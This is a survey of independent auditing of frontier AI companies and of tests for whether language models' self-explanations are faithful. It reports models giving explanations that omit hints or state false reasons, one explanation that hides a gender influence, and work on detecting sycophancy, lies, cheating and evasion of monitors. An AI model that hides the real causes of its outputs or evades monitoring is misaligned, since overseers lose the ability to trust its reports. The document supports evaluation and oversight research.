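| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes: the peak of current practice | Starting point for frontier AI generally |
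| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal | Companies closest to the state of the art |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions that rest on fewer assumptions than at AAL-2, but without ruling out serious deception | No | Research and early pilots |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions that rule out materially significant deception by the company | No | Research, with pilots after those for AAL-3 |

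An audit at either of the lower levels is therefore reliable only if the company has not seriously deceived the auditors. That is a reasonable assumption for many purposes, and financial auditors also depend partly on their clients' records. It is less reasonable when auditors are testing the claim that the company has disclosed every incident.

For deeper audits, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. They suggest that a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or that an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share. A summary would protect the company's secrets, but the auditors would have to check whether the AI system had left anything out.

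### The September letter and what companies have agreed to

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like that of its staff. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and practitioners, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

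1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them and do not make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators disclose and reduce other conflicts of interest.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
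3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
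5. Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk privately with staff. Companies may withhold sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The signatories cite AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to codify these conditions. They note its early adoption in a mental-health evaluation by the research group Transluce, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and in SecureBio's principles. They also want companies to give independent researchers broader access, since a few embedded teams cannot examine everything.

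Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions of some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Readers would need to know what other business Accenture does with Anthropic to judge whether it meets the letter's first condition.

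OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of that pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators.

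The terms support Mowshowitz's reading. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed, but it would not see a failure that arose only in another run. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is not the same as judging OpenAI's claims about them.

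Other companies' proposals would spread the work more widely. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, suggested that rival companies, including several from China, test one another's models. Rivals would have the expertise and an incentive to find faults, but vendors would be even more reluctant to show them trade secrets.

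### Who pays, redacts, withdraws and chooses the tests

An evaluator that takes no fee can still depend on the vendor. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and tokens to run their models, which it uses for research as well as evaluations. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that the need to keep good relationships with companies influenced the project's design and made it slower to challenge redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator should not publish claims it cannot defend, but the report gives readers less help in judging which company is safest than METR's evidence might have allowed.

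Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial ties and that people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They also want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Donations are one such model, but auditors funded this way still depend on the companies for access.

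For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR also offered companies a "silent exit", which let them leave without public notice. The offer probably made recruiting easier, and METR defends the project as a step towards a model that others can repeat. But the silent exit creates a selection problem, because a company could leave if the evidence looked bad, and readers who saw four participants could not tell whether a fifth had dropped out. An evaluator who has to accept such a clause should at least disclose it, as METR did.

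Redaction terms changed quickly during the autumn. Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, and METR did not change its conclusions. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had better terms and much more evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

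According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. It thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Brinsa complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Outsiders would not have learned of the difference between the two versions without METR's access, and they still have to take much of the underlying evidence on trust.

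One partial remedy is to have the evaluator judge the redactions. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted original, assessed Anthropic's redaction decisions against four criteria and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. This marking lets readers know which parts of the argument they can check themselves.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need logs showing this or OpenAI's attestation to publish it. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest to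 something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The attestation rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake as fact. It also makes access to logs much more important, because without them OpenAI could keep a true but embarrassing statement out of the report by declining to attest to it.

The choice of tests matters as much as the right to publish. OpenAI says it scopes independent lab work as open-ended testing, in which outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability, but whoever picks the capability still limits what those teams can find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising the work around developers' safety claims, which evaluators would verify or falsify. In the OpenAI pilot, for example, Apollo will assess the claims that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls and that models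 have not attempted this during internal use.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature. Cotra argues that companies' claims about risk are not standardised enough to audit, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Evaluators can restate the claims themselves, but for the hardest risks they will also have to defend their method, and a vendor can dispute the result by disputing the method. Publishing the method and as much of the evidence as possible lets others judge that dispute.

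### Whether access leads to evidence, and evidence to action

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out the industry's case for a limited outside role. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, sees outside assessment as a complement to internal work. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test its claims by other methods or supply expertise it lacks. The Forum points out that internal teams know their systems best and that full replication takes time and computing power and may expose sensitive techniques. It thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous thresholds.

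Those costs are real, and it makes sense to check the most important results first. But the Forum also lets developers decide when outsiders take part and how deeply they look. A developer that wrongly believes its model is far from a threshold would then order the lightest check when it needed a thorough one. The September letter, which came a year later, would give evaluators enough access to find that mistake.

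The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Miranda Bogen, one of its authors, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks to people outside the company and a duty to fix the faults. Without them, a company could invite evaluators in, advertise their presence and ignore their findings.

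Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. An evaluator who has access but no good test may learn little about the model. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators therefore need better tests, but they still need access because some claims cannot be tested without it.

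The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides the most systematic evidence on whether companies act on evaluators' findings. Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. Companies had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

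The 86 per cent figure may overstate how often companies did nothing, because Casper and colleagues counted only responses that the company documented publicly and explicitly attributed to the finding. Evaluators also have some influence before publication. After reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. But a customer cannot rely on a fix that nobody has announced. An evaluator can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a date by which the vendor will respond in writing, and by retesting afterwards.

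### What the law requires or permits

The EU gives public authorities the broadest powers of the three jurisdictions. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect in August 2026. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to independent outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

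California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to use any. Pressure for a stronger duty is growing. LAist's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California wants mandatory AI audits. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators.

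New York State's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. A 2021 New York City law went further in one area by requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites that law as a warning, because its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

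## Testing explanations by changing the input

An evaluator needs only an ordinary customer account to change part of the input and check whether the output changes as the model's explanation implies. Researchers have built several tests on this idea. Some researchers conclude that self-explanations carry useful information about a model's decisions, while others conclude, compatibly, that they leave out too much to be relied on.

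### Planted hints

In the best-known test, the evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model reliably switches to B, the hint caused the switch, and the evaluator checks whether the model's explanation gives the hint as a reason.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by adding cues that favoured a particular answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. The explanations rarely mentioned the cues and instead gave reasons for the cued answer. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives an example in which a model replaced its earlier reasoning about oil and plants with the claim that oil can break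 down and make more nutrients available.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models that write a chain of thought before answering. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time.

More recent rates are higher. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 models, and found that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost double its rate in Chen and colleagues' study, so much of the apparent progress probably comes from different questions, hints and judging. In *Lie to Me*, changing only the method of judging whether a text acknowledged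 the hint raised one model's rate from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent and lowered another's from 81.0 to 71.9.

The usual score also counts only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a model that blamed the hint every time would get full marks. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) observed this behaviour in *Would this change your answer?* when they asked Claude Opus 4.8 why other models had agreed with a user's opinion about a moral dispute. Opus blamed the user's opinion every time, even when the other model would have reached the same verdict without it. A fair test therefore needs a matching set of cases in which the hint made no difference, and should penalise explanations that blame the hint in those cases.

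### What an unmentioned hint shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. To distinguish the two, the researchers generated 128 responses to each question and calculated how the chance of getting a faithful explanation grows with the number of tries. For the hint about a professor's opinion, the chance reached nearly 0.9 with 16 tries for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. For hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, more tries barely raised the chance.

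The distinction is reasonable, but it is little help to someone who receives only one explanation. If each explanation had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 explanations would mention it about 89 per cent of the time. But an applicant whose refusal letter omits the postcode is not helped if one letter in eight would have included it. Any omission, whatever its cause, contradicts a claim that explanations are complete.

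*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may introduce a slight bias that builds up through the reasoning without making any one step plainly wrong. Each sentence might then be a genuine part of the model's reasoning, even though the hint changed how much each one counted. To investigate this, researchers have to rerun the reasoning from different points, not just change the input.

The second objection is that leading models are no longer swayed by the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In a summary of the paper, they write that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore the hints, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic conceded in that model's system card that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

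Part of the problem is small samples. If hints change only 20 of a model's 1,000 answers and its explanations attribute 14 of those changes to the hints, the observed rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent. The few questions on which a strong model still follows a hint are also likely to be unusual. *Lie to Me* found thousands of cases in which a hint influenced the answer, so hint tests can still yield enough data on some models, but an evaluator of a leading commercial model will need other tests.

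### Changing the facts that the explanation cites

An evaluator can also change facts already in the input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) does this to measure which concepts in a question affect the answer most, then checks whether the explanation mentions them. It tested three models on two sets of questions and found several patterns of unfaithfulness.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested a task close to the loan example. The researchers, from the bank BNY, had eight versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini match each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers and name the three client details that most influenced the choice. They then gave each detail two scores. Its necessity score is the share of runs in which changing only that detail changed the adviser. Its sufficiency score is the share in which the model picked the same adviser when given that detail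 but none of the client's other 17.

The models' rankings of the three details agreed only loosely with either score, with an average correlation of about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. On both measures, in 58 per cent of responses, at least one detail the model had left out scored higher than the lowest-scoring one it had cited.

On a second task, in which models graded the risk of a prompt, the figures were 26 per cent for necessity and 9 per cent for sufficiency. These lower figures don't show that the explanations were better, because each prompt contained only three or four risks. A model that named three had at most one left to omit, whereas each client in the first task had 15 uncited details. Pawar and colleagues also based each score on three runs, and with 15 uncited details, one will sometimes score higher than a cited detail by chance. The 58 per cent is therefore reason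 to suspect that explanations omit important details, but it is not a precise measure of how often they do.

Herrewijnen and colleagues criticize most tests for never measuring sensitivity to wording separately. Pawar and colleagues measured it in a control experiment. When they replaced a risky passage with another expressing the same kind of risk, the model's rating changed about a third of the time. When they replaced the risk the model had ranked first with a contrasting one, the rating changed 71 per cent of the time. An evaluator who reported only the second figure would attribute to the cited risk some changes that rewording alone might have caused.

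GPT-5.4 also omitted a more sufficient client detail less often when it reasoned more, falling from 76 per cent of responses with reasoning switched off to 40 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Its ranking of the details it did cite did not improve steadily. Evaluators should therefore report the reasoning setting as well as the model when they make claims about explanations.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

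An evaluator can also ask the model to propose the change. If the model refused a loan, it might say that it would have approved the application if the applicant had earned £35,000. The evaluator then submits that version in a new conversation and checks whether the model approves it. This test is appealing because the explanation is itself a prediction that the evaluator can check, and because a refused applicant wants to know what would have to be different.

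The proposed change must reverse the decision, and it must be small, since almost any model would approve an applicant who earned £500,000. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models meet one requirement at the expense of the other. By default, they propose changes that reverse the answer but are too large to show where the dividing line lies. The paper reports that models do not spontaneously try to predict their own response to the edited input, and that telling them to do so does not significantly improve the results.

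Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for large models in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten open models to edit film reviews and sentence pairs just enough to reverse the model's own classification. Each doubling in model size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points, and the edits mostly stayed close to the original text.

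Part of that trend may have little to do with self-knowledge. Changing "a wonderful film" to "a dreadful film" will reverse the label from any competent classifier, including the model itself, so a high success rate on film reviews may only show that the model understands reviews. The test is more informative when a model's decisions are idiosyncratic, because general knowledge does not help the model predict them.

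Kalyvas and colleagues also compared prompts. When they had models identify the main reasons for a classification before editing those parts of the text, the edits were smaller and matched human annotators' reasons better, but they reversed the classification less often. The explanations were therefore more plausible but less faithful. A vendor that chose its prompt by asking readers which explanations they preferred could likewise make its explanations less faithful without noticing.

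### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues turn simulatability, how far an explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers, into a score. Their test has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset. It differs from the first in at most two recorded features, such as age and blood pressure.
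3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first case, the answer and the new case. It predicts the first model's answer to the new case twice, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

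NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors get 70 per cent of cases right without explanations and 79 per cent with them. The gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.30, meaning that the explanations reduced the predictors' errors by 30 per cent. A score of 1 would mean that predictors got every case right with explanations, and a negative score would mean that explanations made their predictions less accurate.

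Because the gain is divided by the possible improvement, a rise from 90 to 93 per cent also scores 0.30, though it corrects only three predictions in a hundred instead of nine. Evaluators should therefore ask for both accuracies as well as the ratio, and be wary of comparing scores from tasks of different difficulty.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with five predictor models. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering three medical conditions, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations from every model raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, giving an NSG of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The smallest models did worst, but among commercial models larger ones were not clearly better. NSG varied more with the type of question, averaging 42.8 per cent on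 diabetes and 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas.

Some explanations mislead predictors, which the average does not show. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model and between about 6 and 9 per cent for the leading commercial models they list.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders, so continuing would kill the women. A reader who believed the stated principle would expect GPT-5.2 to continue again, but it chose to swerve. The men died both times, and the explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus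 4.5 did much the same on this question.

Despite this case, the wider results do not suggest that models mainly hide social bias. On the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts relevant to the task.

Some errors also occur because models answer the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could fix. The researchers reran two models many times to estimate the highest NSG each could achieve. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 per cent against an estimated ceiling of 77.8, and gemma-3-27B-it scored 34.9 against 91.0. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100 per cent.

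NSG has limits that matter to an outside evaluator. The main results cover yes-or-no decisions about cases described by a few standard features, and most uses of language models are very different. The score also depends on the predictors, since stronger ones might get more from an explanation or need it less. Finally, a false explanation can score well if it happens to predict the model's decisions. For example, an explanation might cite income when the model actually uses postcode, and still predict well because the two usually change together.

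### Sufficiency and reports of inner states

Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, set a stricter standard by testing whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the output by itself. Their measure, self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff), uses the model to test its own explanation. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then writes other inputs that would fit the explanation and answers those. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one.

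In the bank's case, the model might explain a refusal by citing high debts and a short work history. It would then invent other applicants with both problems. If it refused them all, the explanation would be sufficient. If it approved half of them, something else must have contributed to the first refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues find that explanations are generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models do little better. In a presentation of the work, they point out that the set-up favours the model, since it chooses which alternative inputs fit its explanation. An explanation could still score poorly without being at fault if the model writes applicants who do not really match it, so an evaluator should read a sample of them.

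The paper also proves that an explanation can be sufficient for one population and insufficient for another, unless it completely determines the output. For example, "high debts" may account for every refusal among applicants from a single town but not across the country. A vendor that reports sufficient explanations should therefore say which applicants they are sufficient for.

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tests a different kind of self-explanation, a model's report of its own state. Grok 4, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each action, the model had to rate how unpleasant its state was from 1 to 7. In some runs, the model was offered a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state. The tool had no effect on the task, and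 no run succeeded.

After using the tool, models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect in all four models. The soothing description produced the full drop even when Szeider paired it with a bland response. Two models still lowered their ratings when told to ignore such language and report only on progress.

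One weakness is that the models chose when to use the tools. If they used the soothing one when their ratings were unusually high, the ratings would tend to fall afterwards anyway. But that would not easily explain why the wording of the description mattered so much. Szeider allows that the reports may be unfaithful, or that they may faithfully track some internal state that the wording changed. Either way, a falling rating is not evidence that the work is going better.

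### How these results fit together

Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000, approves everyone who earns more than £40,000, and decides by postcode for everyone in between. It refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and gives low income as the reason.

Someone who reads this explanation will correctly predict that the model would approve the same applicant on £45,000, so the explanation improves predictions, as Mayne and colleagues found. But the model would also approve other people on £30,000 who live in a favoured postcode, which makes the explanation insufficient, as Nguyen and colleagues found. Changing only the applicant's postcode would reverse the refusal, so the postcode is an influential detail that the explanation omits, like those Pawar and colleagues repeatedly found. One partly true explanation can produce all three results.

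The numbers are also compatible. The highest NSG that any model achieved, 36.5 per cent, leaves almost two-thirds of the predictors' errors in place. Ratings of distress differ from reasons for a decision, so a model could explain its loan decisions well and still give distress ratings that follow the wording of a tool.

A vendor can accurately say that its model's explanations help people predict what the model will do. To say that the explanations give the reasons for a decision, the vendor needs a model that passes the stricter tests, and no model has yet passed all of them.

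### Searching for the real cause

All these tests need someone to decide which facts to change, and in open-ended work the cause may be something nobody would think of. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to look for such causes. The system runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An AI agent picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt in each one and measuring how often the behaviour recurs. A separate AI judge then checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs roughly one to two dollars.

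In one investigation, an agent asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, although it had traced the arithmetic correctly a few lines earlier.

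Further experiments showed that most of the errors occurred only when both names were present. Gemma gave the right range about 83 per cent of the time with only "max" renamed, and about 93 per cent with only "min" renamed. An evaluator who started from neutral names and added just one of the two would have seen few mistakes, and might have wrongly concluded that both names were harmless. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs really did hardly helped, since Gemma still got the range wrong 73 per cent of the time.

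CHIVE also finds false reasons in the chain of thought. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity might still have played some part, but position mattered far more, and the model didn't mention position in its reasoning.

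Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on CHIVE's written explanations, because they expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss a cause. The measured effects are still more clear-cut than they would be in practice, since the researchers kept only edits that moved the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15, and excluded cases with no coherent cause.

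They then used the results to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on planted hints, which they had not seen in training. After training, the two models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts but had no such training.

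Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at saying when a hint had influenced it rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the new explanations helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because explaining odd behaviour in open-ended conversations is a different task from explaining classifications of tidy records.

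The training therefore improved the skill an evaluator needs least, since anyone who can name an edit can run it and see what happens. A model's own explanation would be most useful when it named a cause nobody had thought to test, and the training did not reliably improve explanations of that kind.

### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

If Sarkar is right that a model cannot draw on its earlier computation, it should explain its behaviour no better than another model given data on the same behaviour. Researchers call any advantage over the other model "privileged access". Without it, an evaluator could get equally good explanations from a model outside the vendor's control.

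Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual test in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour, trained another on the same data about the first, and compared their predictions. Models generally predicted themselves better than the other models did, but not when asked whether a hint would change their answer. Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find a self-prediction advantage with hints. Most recently, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate role, called the observer, in which it answers questions about its own conduct.

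The results differ partly because the outsiders had different chances to learn about the model:

| Study | What the model had to do | What the outsider had | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict whether a hint would change its answer | The same training data | None |
| Li and colleagues | Predict whether a hint would change its answer | The same training data | Yes |
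| Karvonen and colleagues | Predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its behaviour | The same training data | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Explain a decision so that others can predict similar ones | The same case and the same answer, with no training on the model | 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Detect its own sycophancy, lies and cheating | The same training data | 0.907 against 0.684 and 0.647 |

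Each score in the last row is the probability that the detector rates a random case of misconduct as more suspicious than a random innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Karvonen and colleagues used the same two models as Li and colleagues (Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B) but got opposite results. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. The effect may be fragile, or a model may first have to learn its general habits before any inside knowledge shows. Learning those habits would take more data for varied behaviour than for hints.

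Mayne and colleagues' finding does not contradict theirs. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. These substitute models had never learned about the original model, so the result does not show whether they could have learned to explain it just as well. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have learned facts about itself in training without being able to inspect its reasoning.

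The comparison in the November paper exaggerates the observer's advantage over outside models. The two outside models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647, but another outside model without that training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. The training may have been a poor fit for the outside models. The observer's lead over the best outside model was only 0.079, and it disappeared when both sides reasoned before stating a probability (0.823 and 0.822). The paper covers one model, and one of its tests has only 40 cases.

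Models' explanations probably draw on some information that outsiders lack in some tasks, which is more than Sarkar's argument allows. But this advantage is too small and inconsistent for a vendor to ask for trust in an explanation just because the model is describing itself. An evaluator can test whether a particular product has the advantage by giving a strong outside model the same transcript and checking whether the product's explanations are more accurate than the outside model's guesses.

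### What a good score means after training

Vendors can now train models directly for many of these tests. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted words into questions. They rewarded a model for mentioning an inserted word in its explanation if the word had changed its answer, and for leaving the word out if it had not. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says Jordan wanted to be helpful. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, the explanation should mention secrecy.

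The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on questions the models had not been trained on. The reward also penalised mentions of harmless insertions, so models could not score well by blaming everything. Cheah and colleagues checked for two other tricks, writing very short explanations and copying out the question, and report that neither accounts for the gains. They also found that models trained only to answer yes or no about what had swayed them could learn to recognise an influence but still left it out of their explanations.

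The improvement was real, but little of it transferred between types of inserted text. Training Llama 3.1 8B on random words improved it a little on inserted user opinions, but training it on user opinions did not improve it on random words. Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues cite a similar result by Hase and Potts, whose training method gained 35 percentage points on planted hints and 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A bank should not assume that a model trained to mention planted hints will also mention using a postcode.

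A model can score well on the standard hint test even if its explanations are unreliable. Before Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to explain itself, it cited the user's opinion as a reason for its answer in 1 per cent of the cases in which that opinion had influenced the answer. After training, it did so in 84 per cent, which would be a high score on the hint test. But it also cited the opinion in 82 per cent of the cases in which the opinion had made no difference, so its explanations barely distinguished the two.

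A vendor can also train a model to ignore hints, as *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* tried to do for nine biases. Users get less biased answers, but the evaluator has fewer cases to test and still doesn't know whether the model's explanations would mention the influences that remain.

Vendors may still have reason to use such training. In the November paper, training the observer also made the ordinary assistant more forthcoming, raising the score for simply asking it about its conduct from 0.776 to 0.892. But the paper advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant's behaviour, since the assistant could learn to misbehave in ways that the observer misses. Training can also change the behaviour that a model has learned to describe, so the evaluator should measure each edit's effect on the finished model and not accept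 results from an earlier version.

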